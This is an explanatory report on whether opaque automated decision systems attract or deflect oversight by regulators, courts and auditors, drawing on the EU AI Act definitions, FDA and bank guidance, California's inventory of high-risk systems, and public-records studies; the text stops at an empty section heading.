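# Does opacity attract or deflect oversight of automated decision systems?

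## What opacity and oversight mean, and how one could affect the other

Automated decision systems are software that makes or significantly influences decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a job interview, whom an inspector visits, and who is released before trial. Some apply a few short rules. Others are statistical models whose individual outputs even their builders struggle to explain. Regulators, courts, auditors and journalists have limited time, and it is not obvious whether they spend more or less of it on the systems they find hardest to understand.

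Two cases suggest opposite answers. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, scored students for possible grant abuse using their type of education, age and distance from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. By contrast, researchers have widely studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) found COMPAS data in 81 of 558 research articles on fairness. The two systems also differ in country, stakes and ownership, so comparing them cannot show whether opacity attracts or deflects oversight.

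### Rules, models and complexity

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) count a decision as automated if software makes it or supplies information that a person uses, wholly or in part, to make it. This definition is broader than that of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies its stricter standards only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The broader definition covers both DUO's score and COMPAS, since each goes to a person who formally decides.

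In a rule-based system, people write the decision rules, for example as a formula or a points table. A trained model, which can be anything from a short regression to a large neural network, gets its decision rule from data. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, point out that "algorithm" is ambiguous for trained models. It can mean either the procedure that learns a pattern from past cases or the learned model that applies the pattern to a new person. The people who wrote a rule-based system can, in principle, explain to an overseer why each rule is there. Nobody wrote a trained model's rule, so an overseer with questions about it has to look at the data and the training procedure.

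Whether a system is rule-based or trained does not determine how complex it is. Complexity is a matter of how many inputs, steps and interactions a person must follow to work out why a system gave its output. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American judges consult on pretrial release, is a short points table that anyone can work through by hand. It is still a trained model, because its points come from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). The designers weighted each factor by how strongly it raised the odds of, for example, a missed court date. Rule-based systems can also be complex. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, warn that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can exceed what a human mind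 can follow.

Rystrøm and colleagues point out that, even in the simplest systems, understanding a rule is different from understanding its effect on a population. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Any clerk can read it, but it may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave. Somebody has to look at the outcomes to find this out, because reading the code will not reveal it.

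### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the general word for an outsider's inability to see how a system decides. The standard account of where it comes from is Jenna Burrell's, from 2016, which Cobbe and colleagues summarise. Burrell named three sources:

- deliberate secrecy, as when a company conceals a model or its data to protect its business;
- a lack of technical literacy in the person looking;
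- a mismatch between the way machine learning works and the way people reason.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell's description of a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

Opacity depends partly on the observer's technical literacy, so the same page of code can be opaque to a judge and clear to a programmer. But *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a complex enough model can be roughly as opaque to experts as to laypeople. Even people competent to understand it in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to go through.

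The other two sources differ in whether disclosure removes them. If the owner published everything, secrecy would disappear, but technical opacity would remain because the model itself is hard for people to understand. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) draws nearly the same line, between "accidental" opacity (institutional secrecy, poor documentation, bad interfaces), which organisations can and should reduce, and opacity intrinsic to complex models, which they can only manage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses that Burrell drew the distinctions with remedies in mind. For example, a disclosure order does little for a judge who cannot read the model, and a lawyer still needs the file after taking a statistics course if the agency has refused to release it.

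Cobbe and colleagues add a less familiar kind, "unwitting" opacity, which arises when the people running a system never think to record what a reviewer would later need. The DUO score seems to be an example. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that outside researchers found no documented justification for the weights, so even publishing all three factors in full would not have explained why they were weighted as they were.

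Secrecy and complexity vary independently, and real systems fill all four combinations:

| | Open | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Public Safety Assessment (US): nine factors, published weights | DUO student-grant score (Netherlands): three factors, unknown to most of the students' lawyers |
| **More complex** | Family-benefits risk model, 2025 version (France): 17 variables at one stage of design, source code online | Family-benefits risk model, earlier version (France): source code withheld |

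The PSA uses nine factors to estimate three outcomes, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists as failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Utah State Courts' *PSA FAQs* confirm that the foundation behind the tool has released the full list of factors and weights. In DUO's case, most of the lawyers Amnesty International interviewed did not know that a risk profile existed until the press revealed it in June 2023.

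The French pair is the most instructive because the agency and purpose stay the same. Cnaf (2026), the national family-benefits agency, describes a model that helps inspectors aim their checks at the riskiest files. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that the new version had 17 variables, but it also presented a second variant, so the final count may differ. In January 2026, Cnaf published its model's source code online for the first time. Five days later, according to a court filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group that is suing over the system, the agency was still defending the secrecy of the version in dispute. The agency chose what to disclose, and the difficulty of the mathematics did not dictate that choice.

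The system in the bottom row uses only seventeen variables, so "more complex" here just means more complex than a points table. A stricter classification would reserve that row for systems such as large neural networks. The table omits COMPAS because its vendor keeps the formula private, so outsiders cannot determine which row it belongs in, even if the formula is simple.

### Oversight, and how to count it

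Oversight is checking by someone with the standing to object or correct, such as a caseworker who can overrule a score, an auditor, a regulator, a court, a legislature, a journalist or a researcher. Cobbe and colleagues borrow a model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor gives an account to a forum, which can deliberate on it and impose consequences. Bovens lists at least five such relationships: political (to elected representatives), legal (to courts), administrative (to auditors and regulators), professional (to peers) and social (to civil society and individuals). These forums differ greatly in their power to impose consequences, from courts, which can annul a decision, to researchers, who can mostly just embarrass the people who made it.

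In rough order, the work of oversight runs as follows:

1. deciding which systems count, through legal definitions and through registers, the official lists of the automated decision systems that public bodies use;
2. getting access to code, data and documents;
3. testing whole systems, usually by audit;
4. reviewing single decisions;
5. exposing failures in public, through news coverage, blame and the discovery of harm;
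6. enforcing the law, through investigations and penalties.

Raw counts of audits or scandals mislead, because simple systems may vastly outnumber complex ones. A better measure is the scrutiny rate, which is the share of systems of a given kind in use that someone has examined. Suppose auditors examine 10 of a country's 20 neural networks and 30 of its 300 points tables. Points tables account for three quarters of the audits, but a neural network is five times as likely to be audited. The hard part of calculating the rate is usually finding out how many systems are in use.

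### Why opacity might attract oversight

The attraction claim is that opaque systems draw more oversight than transparent ones with roughly equal stakes and reach. Its supporters can point to at least four causes.

Unease is the most intuitive of them. Levy and colleagues call "algorithm" a charged word that people use to invoke a powerful and sometimes mysterious technology. People who cannot see how a machine judged them may well demand that somebody check. Psychologists call an individual version of this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is right. A caseworker with that tendency will second-guess the score more often. Novelty can also draw attention. Levy and colleagues suggest that talk of artificial intelligence makes people picture humanlike machines, perhaps distracting them from less glamorous technologies that already have power over their lives.

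Legal triggers for oversight are more mechanical. A law on "AI" may cover trained models but not points tables, regardless of which does more harm. When Amnesty International examined the DUO case in 2024, it was still unclear whether an algorithm like DUO's would count as an "AI system" under the EU's AI Act.

Research interest is another possible sign of oversight, and COMPAS is the usual example. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits an investigation of the score by the news organisation ProPublica with helping to propel the field of algorithmic fairness. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists the COMPAS data in 30 studies, behind only two older datasets on income and credit. But this is weaker evidence of oversight than it may appear, because many of those researchers used the data as a benchmark for new fairness methods, which doesn't require checking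 COMPAS itself. The 2019 paper also found that researchers had generally taken ProPublica's files as given, including an important processing error.

The stated subject of an academic paper is also a poor guide to the kind of system it examines. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited research on AI in government and found that 31% of papers motivate their work with a different kind of system from the one they study. They give the example of a paper that opens with the dangers of black-box risk scores and then examines a rule-based benefits calculator. The 31% includes mismatches in any direction, so it does not show how often papers invoke opaque systems but study simple ones.

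If opacity attracts oversight at all, it probably does so when outsiders have noticed it, because people can't be uneasy or curious about something they don't know exists. Defence lawyers and reporters knew that COMPAS existed and that they could not see inside it, whereas most of the lawyers in the DUO cases did not know there was anything to examine.

### Why opacity might deflect oversight

The deflection claim holds that opaque systems draw less oversight, or less effective oversight, than comparable transparent ones. Effectiveness matters because a system can go through many checks that would never have caught its faults.

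The first way opacity can affect oversight is by making systems harder to examine. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and was refused on the grounds that the system was a third party's intellectual property. Secrecy makes access difficult before any examination begins, and technical opacity then makes the examination take more of specialists' time.

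Overseers' lack of expertise could also deflect oversight from opaque systems, but only if it hinders oversight more as systems become more complex. Holstege and colleagues attribute inadequate oversight of algorithmic decisions to limited enforcement capacity and lack of awareness, but the case they studied was a rule with three inputs. If overseers are too stretched to catch problems in a rule that simple, these limits protect simple systems as well. A greater effect on complex systems is plausible but would need separate evidence.

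When responsibility is spread across several parties, each can blame another. Rystrøm and colleagues identify these parties as the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. Levy and colleagues describe how Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers for Covid-19 vaccines. Staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that had not worked properly, but it had applied the rules its designers gave it. The appeal to complexity deflected blame even though the system was not a trained model.

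The remaining cause is deference. In individuals it appears as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to stop checking, even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Institutions also defer, and American administrative law has more than a century of examples.

### From checking substance to checking procedure

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) tries to explain how courts and Congress have coped with expert agencies whose work they cannot follow. The key term is scrutability, which is how easily the people who must oversee or contest government action can understand it. Caputo divides it into decisional scrutability, which is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision, and responsibility scrutability, which is whether they can tell who is answerable for it.

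A new technology may create problems that only specialists can handle, leading the legislature to set up an agency of specialists. Their decisions are then too technical for a generalist judge to check on the merits, because checking would mean redoing the expert work. The judge can still ask whether the agency held a hearing, kept a record and gave reasons. Over time, judges come to focus on those questions, which Caputo calls "procedural proxies" for substantive review.

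The first example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. By 1913 the Supreme Court had held that judges could not review the commission's substantive conclusions, only whether its record showed sufficient evidence and fair procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 extended this approach to the mass programmes of the New Deal. When environmental and nuclear regulation arrived, the courts developed "hard look" review, which examines whether an agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision adequately. Judges began to inspect agencies' reasoning more closely, but largely not whether their conclusions were right. In 1983 the Supreme Court let stand the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanent waste storage would have no significant environmental impact, reasoning that judges should defer to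 the agency under that sort of uncertainty. A year later, in deliberations over a technical air-pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly admitted, "when I get so confused, I go with the agency."

This history concerns agencies and applies to software only by analogy, but the same temptation is easy to recognise. A judge reviewing DUO's three factors can ask why living near one's parents should suggest fraud, but when reviewing a model with many thousands of weights, the same judge will more likely ask whether someone carried out an impact assessment, logged the outputs and kept a human in the loop. Those questions are reasonable, but a model can meet all of these requirements and still get people's cases wrong. Overseers also have an advantage with software, because a tester can run a model on a million invented applicants, which nobody could do with a railway commission.

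Procedure also accumulates. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Measured by volume, that is heavy scrutiny, but it may not have tested the number any better. Opacity could likewise attract more procedure while deflecting effective scrutiny, so both claims could be true of the same system.

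Overseers who don't understand an institution may also curb its power instead of deferring to it. Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent decisions against agencies, from the withdrawal of deference to their legal interpretations in 2024 to the end of their heads' protection from presidential removal in June 2026, as an attempt to move power to institutions the justices understand. Politics also explains a good part of these decisions, and Caputo grants that it shaped the earlier episodes as well. But if this reading is even partly right, the agencies' inscrutability led to decades of leniency and then to a backlash.

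The direction of the effect could also change from one step of oversight to the next. A trained model might be more likely than a points table to fall under a statute and appear on a register, but harder to test after that and more newsworthy when it fails. A secret system might escape every early check, then draw intense attention after a leak. These effects would partly cancel in an overall average, so the average could be near zero even if opacity mattered a great deal at every step.

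## Deciding which systems count: legal definitions and official registers

Before an auditor or a court can examine a system, somebody has to decide that the rules cover it. That person often works for the organisation that built or runs the system, and relies on a legal definition and a form. Some definitions depend on how the software works, and others depend on how it affects people.

### What counts as an AI system in the EU

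The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, first defines the systems it covers by their technique. It applies to machine-based systems that have some autonomy and that infer "how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) breaks the definition into seven elements. Inference is the element that most often determines whether a system counts, because nearly all software runs on a machine and influences something. The autonomy requirement is also easy to meet, since a program that takes typed-in answers and produces a recommendation by itself is autonomous enough. A system does not have to learn after deployment to meet the definition.

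The Commission places inference mainly in the building phase of a system, whereas in ordinary usage a model infers when it produces an output for a new case. The test is therefore whether the builders used techniques that learn a model from data or reason from encoded knowledge. The Act's preamble contrasts such systems with software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission nevertheless excludes some trained models and includes some rule-based systems, so the definition doesn't simply separate one group from the other.

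The Commission describes four groups of systems that can fall outside the definition. One group is tools for improving mathematical optimisation, such as machine-learning models that replace the slow parts of a weather simulation, like turbulence, or that predict traffic on a satellite network so the operator can allocate bandwidth. Some of these models could be neural networks that no human can follow, but they fall outside the definition because they speed up an established calculation.

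Basic data processing is probably the exclusion that matters most to governments. It covers software such as database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards, which follow fixed instructions written by people, with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. Many benefit rules work this way. DUO's three-factor score also seems to fit the exclusion, if officials simply chose its weights.

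The next category is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission gives the example of a chess program that searches ahead by minimax (assuming that each side will play its best move) and rates positions with a formula. The program falls outside the definition because nobody trained it on data. It is simple only in that sense, since a person might have to follow millions of positions to work out why it chose a move.

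Only the exclusion for simple prediction refers to something like complexity. It covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", such as those that forecast tomorrow's temperature from last week's average or a customer's waiting time from the past mean. The Commission concedes that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance. Read literally, this test would also exclude a large neural network that predicts no better than an average. That is strange, because a regulator ought to be very interested in a public body that uses such a network to make decisions about people.

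The Commission does count expert systems as AI. These are programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules written down by human specialists, and the Commission gives early medical-diagnosis programs as an example. An expert system is supposed to differ from basic data processing in that it reasons, by chaining rules together or searching among them, whereas a database filter only executes instructions. This distinction is hard to apply to a benefits calculator with thousands of intersecting rules, which could plausibly be either. The guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so a program can be called an expert system and still not count as AI.

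### The dispute over regression

The most contested passage concerns linear and logistic regression, the methods behind many risk scores, including the PSA's. The Commission excludes systems that accelerate or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is excluded, or that the exclusion covers newer software that makes regression run faster. In the next sentence, the Commission adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, without making clear which models it means.

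The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, objected when the Commission first published the text in February 2025. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that regression is out of scope only when it is used to speed up a computation. It cites a later paragraph of the Commission's text that distinguishes improving a system's computational performance from adjusting its "decision making models". On this reading, the Act covers an agency that uses logistic regression to judge who is eligible for public assistance, because that use falls in the second category.

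This seems the better reading, because the Commission's list of AI systems includes fraud detectors that learn from labelled transactions, and logistic regression is a standard way to build one. The examples under simple prediction are all averages or similarly trivial estimates, and a regression on a dozen personal characteristics is much more complex. But the other reading is not absurd, and an agency that wants to stay outside the Act can cite a sentence to support it.

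In a further complaint, the ICCL cites the preamble, which says that a system goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough, and on that reading it is hard to see how a model that infers could count as basic. It also calls the Commission's reasoning bizarre for treating many years of established use as a sign that a method is basic. DUO's score makes that criterion look especially unfortunate, because long use may only mean that nobody has checked the method.

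The Commission kept all the disputed passages in its final text of 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, a short regression is more likely than a neural network to fall outside the Act, even when both are used to make the same decisions about the same people.

### From definition to duties

The European Commission expects that the "vast majority" of systems that count as AI under the Act will face no requirements under it. The Act bans a few practices, imposes transparency rules on some systems and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits. The technique no longer matters much at this stage, so a small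 trained model and an enormous one belong to the same category if both are used to decide who gets a benefit.

A provider whose system has a listed use can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but must then document that assessment and enter the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in 2026, shortened the entry but kept the obligation, and its preamble calls registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. A provider that opts out of the high-risk category therefore leaves a record that others can question, whereas one that decides its points table is not an AI system has nothing to register.

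The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

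As of December 2026, the Act's bans are in force but its high-risk duties are not. A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep supplying the same type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This favours old systems over new ones, regardless of their complexity. The original Act gave systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

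### When a clinician can check the software

American law on medical software has a rule that depends directly on whether the user can see the basis for a recommendation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

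1. it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace;
2. it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines;
3. it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
4. it enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

The last condition concerns opacity. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises developers to explain in plain language what inputs the software needs, how they developed the algorithm, what data they relied on and how well it did in validation. The output should also alert the clinician to things like missing patient data. The FDA asks for this background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

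Using machine learning or keeping a trade secret does not automatically disqualify a product from exemption from device regulation. But the FDA says it helps if clinicians can see how the logic applied to the particular patient, which is difficult to show for a large neural network. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more a tool is a black box to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device.

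Even a fully legible tool can fail the condition if clinicians have no time to review its reasoning. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review. It reasons that urgency increases automation bias because a hurried clinician cannot weigh other information. In 2022 the agency had dealt with time pressure under another of the four conditions, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In one of the FDA's examples, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

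This exemption is the clearest legal support for the claim that opacity attracts oversight. It leaves software to clinicians only if they can check it; otherwise, a federal regulator oversees it. But the exemption is only as good as the checking, and the legal test is whether the developer intended to make review possible, not whether busy doctors do it. Software can also be regulated for reasons other than opacity. A program that reads a heart rate from an electrocardiogram is a device, however simple its method.

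### The bank guidance leaves out both ends

American bank regulators have long asked banks to manage "model risk", the danger of making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies that supervise banks replaced their main guidance on it, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates.

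Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the complexity requirement is new. The agencies now exclude simple spreadsheet-style arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, thinks the narrower definition is meant to cover fewer systems and to help banks that had been unsure which systems counted.

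So far this fits the attraction claim, since simple systems drop out and complex ones stay in. But the agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Their stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". These exclusions don't fit the attraction claim, because the systems are among the hardest to understand. That leaves models complex enough to count but conventional enough for the regulators to know what to ask about them.

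The regulators adjust their expectations largely to the complexity of the bank as a whole. The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) says that model risk management should match a bank's size, complexity and risk profile. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. A bank also risks little by ignoring the guidance, because the OCC states that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism.

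At the same time, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, the bank models most obviously used to make decisions about individuals. The general guidance will still cover them if they are complex enough. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had just left out.

### Laws that go by effect

Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, regardless of how the software reaches them. It has exceptions for cases such as explicit consent, but it applies on the same terms to a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of unemployment and to a neural network that refuses it for reasons nobody can state.

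Article 22 covers only decisions made by automated means alone, so an agency can avoid it by giving the output to an official who makes the formal decision, as DUO did with its score. In 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In both situations the dispute is about how much the human contributes, so a simple system doesn't automatically escape Article 22. It may even be more likely to be covered, because it is more tempting to let software apply a simple rule without human review.

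Under an effect-based definition, someone still has to judge which effects are significant. California has asked its agencies to make that judgement themselves, and the results are not encouraging.

### California's inventory

A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The law combines the two types of definition. A system must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, wording close to that of New York City's hiring-audit law. It is high-risk if it is used to "assist" or replace a human decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect. The word "assist" means that a system counts even when an official makes the final decision,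 whereas Article 22 can exclude such a system.

For its first inventory, the California Department of Technology sent 204 agencies the definition of a high-risk automated decision system and asked which ones they had. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), published that January, records that 198 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system.

This was plainly wrong. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, a news report on the second inventory, notes that the prison system had been using COMPAS for at least a decade. The state's employment department had a fraud-detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. Neither system was obscure, and COMPAS was the better known of the two.

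The second inventory came out in June 2026. This time the department surveyed 182 agencies, partly because it now treated the state university as one agency and no longer counted its campuses separately. It received 175 replies and excused the other seven, mostly because another agency had answered for them. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use:

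| System | What it is for | Method, as the agency describes it |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Guiding prisoners' rehabilitation plans | Scores based on a 74-question interview |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Setting priority for prison courses and level of parole supervision | Age, gender and criminal record, giving a level from 1 to 5 |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Suggesting sanctions for parole violations and whether to end parole | Combines the CSRA level with the violation's severity and other ratings |
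| Proctorio | Flagging possible cheating in exams | Rates behaviour, using data such as face and gaze detection |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Flagging essays that AI may have written | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote the text |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Flagging unemployment claims for further checks | Business rules and matches with outside data, giving a risk score |

Two more entries covered a tool the cannabis regulator was developing, which uses an OpenAI model to judge whether packaging appeals to children, and the state university's abandoned experiment with a customised chatbot for screening job applications.

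The list is not weighted towards complex systems. The CSRA is simple enough that the prison system trains some of its staff to work it out by hand, and the parole system looks much like a lookup table with some arithmetic attached. The same department uses the CSRA and COMPAS on the same people, but the CSRA is a short calculation from a criminal record, while COMPAS produces a proprietary score from a long interview. State regulations require the department to use both, so their existence was a matter of public law. Both were missing from the first inventory and appeared in the second, so there is no visible sign that opacity affected whether the department reported them.

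It may have affected the safeguards. The department says it uses the CSRA as a "second opinion" on COMPAS, to avoid relying on a single "black box", and its counsellors can override a COMPAS score that seems wrong. The CSRA's automated scores have no such override, although a CSRA level of 5 bars a prisoner from the state's community re-entry programmes. A prisoner who disputes a score must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record, because the prison department cannot change the score. An appeal could correct a mistaken conviction, but it would not help someone who thinks the formula gives too much weight to a correct one.

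This comparison covers only two tools, and they serve different purposes, since COMPAS assesses needs and the CSRA predicts arrest. Still, officials allow themselves to question only the score they consider opaque.

### How the agencies screened themselves

The technology department attributed the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. That is probably part of the explanation, but the meetings it describes were with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Such meetings are more likely to remove doubtful entries than to reveal missing ones. Agencies could add systems after the deadline, but an agency that had answered "none" may never have had to defend that answer.

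The department asked four screening questions. The first three were whether the system's automated features were switched on, whether it materially affected real people, and in what area of life it did so. The fourth was whether it produced "a simplified output that was used for immediate decision making" or a more complex output that fed into a wider review.

This last question is about the complexity of the output, not of the model. A neural network with a billion weights can produce a single number, and a set of basic formulas can produce a 40-page report. The question comes from the phrase "simplified output" in the statute. It makes some sense, because an official can adopt a score without thinking but has to do some work to get a decision out of a long report. But it also gives agencies a way to avoid being covered, since a system that supplies officials with a large amount of analysis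 may shape their decisions just as much, and in ways that are harder to trace.

Six agencies reconsidered and withdrew their entries for seven systems. Each cited the absence of simplified output and said the system had no material effect on any natural person. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, including those of two transport-research tools, a cybersecurity product, software for analysing legislative bills, and a science museum system whose automated features were disabled.

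The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system for analysing data on its case services, saying that the system only compiles data, which the statute exempts. The state's health-care information department withdrew a funding portal, saying that it uses no machine learning, statistical modelling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". If the portal does determine eligibility, it presumably does so by fixed rules. The agency also claims that the portal materially affects nobody, which may be correct and would be enough to exclude it whatever its method. But the argument about method would also exclude a rule-based system that decided who receives food assistance. The AI Act's definition has the same gap, although this statute otherwise classifies systems by their effects.

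Some rule-based systems are listed. The parole system is on the list because its agency put it there. Under the same statute, another agency with similar software could argue that the software used no model or analytics and leave it off. The technology department gives advice, but each agency decides for itself.

The limits on subject matter may exclude more systems than the limits on technique. The statute names housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The department takes this list to exclude other areas, such as tax, although the statute introduces it with the word "including". The employment department still put its fraud system on the inventory by adding "unemployment insurance" as a separate category. CalMatters also points out that the inventory omits the state's generative-AI pilots and the university's contract for ChatGPT. Those are general-purpose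 assistants, and whether they influence decisions about people depends on how staff use them, which an inventory of products is poorly suited to recording.

### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Coverage is low in Britain as well as in California. British central government departments are supposed to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records as of January 2025. It could not say what share of the tools in use that was, because nobody had a complete count.

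The Netherlands has a better figure because its national auditor, the Court of Audit, surveyed government directly. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they named 433 systems. About 5% of these were in the country's public algorithm register. Both registers have grown since, so the present gaps may be smaller. But the survey was about AI and would have missed most plain rule-based systems. A scrutiny rate that uses such a register, or even the survey, as its denominator will therefore leave out an unknown number of systems, and probably more of the simple ones.

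## Getting access: secrecy, trade secrets and the cost of openness

Outsiders cannot check a system just by knowing that it exists. To check a rule-based system, they need the rules, which may already be in a statute, and the code, which shows whether the programmers implemented them correctly. To check a trained model, they need the training code, which shows the method the builders used, the separate model file, which contains the decision rule, and the training data, since only that can show which past cases the rule came from. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calls these three the "holy trinity" of algorithmic accountability. Even someone who has all three may not know how often the system was wrong in practice about the people it scored.

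An agency with a trained model therefore has more to withhold, and it can release some parts while keeping others. Journalists and researchers usually start with a freedom-of-information request, and people harmed by a decision can also sue. Either way, the agency tends to answer that no record exists, that a vendor owns the material, or that releasing it would let people game the system.

### What public-records requests turned up

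In the standard American study of such requests, *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 open-records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, in areas such as policing, pretrial release and child protection. They wanted to find out what policy judgements the programs embodied and whether the programs were useful and fair. In almost every case, the agencies did not supply enough information to tell.

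Vendors and agencies often claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that missing records were a bigger obstacle. Many agencies had never recorded what they wanted a program to achieve or how they had tested it, and their contractors had told them little about how it was built. Even if a court overrules a trade-secret claim, it can't order an agency to hand over documents that don't exist.

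Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was the exception. It owned its child-protection model and was free to release what it liked, so it supplied the full list of factors and weights, along with a detailed account of how university researchers had developed the model. That model had dozens of inputs, compared with the PSA's nine. Yet some courts that used the PSA refused requests for information about it, citing an agreement with the foundation behind it. Since the PSA's weights are public, these refusals mainly withheld information about how it was developed and tested.

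These requests are now at least eight years old, and newer studies tend to cover a wider range of technology. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov, 2024) examines access to public records about "smart city" tools such as licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and wastewater monitors. Many of these tools collect data without making decisions about people, so refusals to release records about them are only loosely comparable. But they show that secrecy often starts before anyone asks about an algorithm. Cities often withhold even the purchase contracts, and New Orleans gave incomplete and inaccurate records to The Lens, a local newsroom that had asked about the city's surveillance technology.

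Public servants outside the United States described a different situation. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people, mostly officials and contractors, who worked on machine-learning projects for public bodies in five countries. None raised trade secrets as a problem. Many of their agencies had built the models in-house or had paid consultants for their time and kept the intellectual property. The British and Dutch prison systems had even published the weights of the logistic regressions they used to predict reoffending. This suggests that trade secrecy depends a lot on how an agency obtained its model. It doesn't show that trade secrecy is rare in those countries, because people who agree to such an interview are probably more open than average.

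### Why an agency might prefer secrecy

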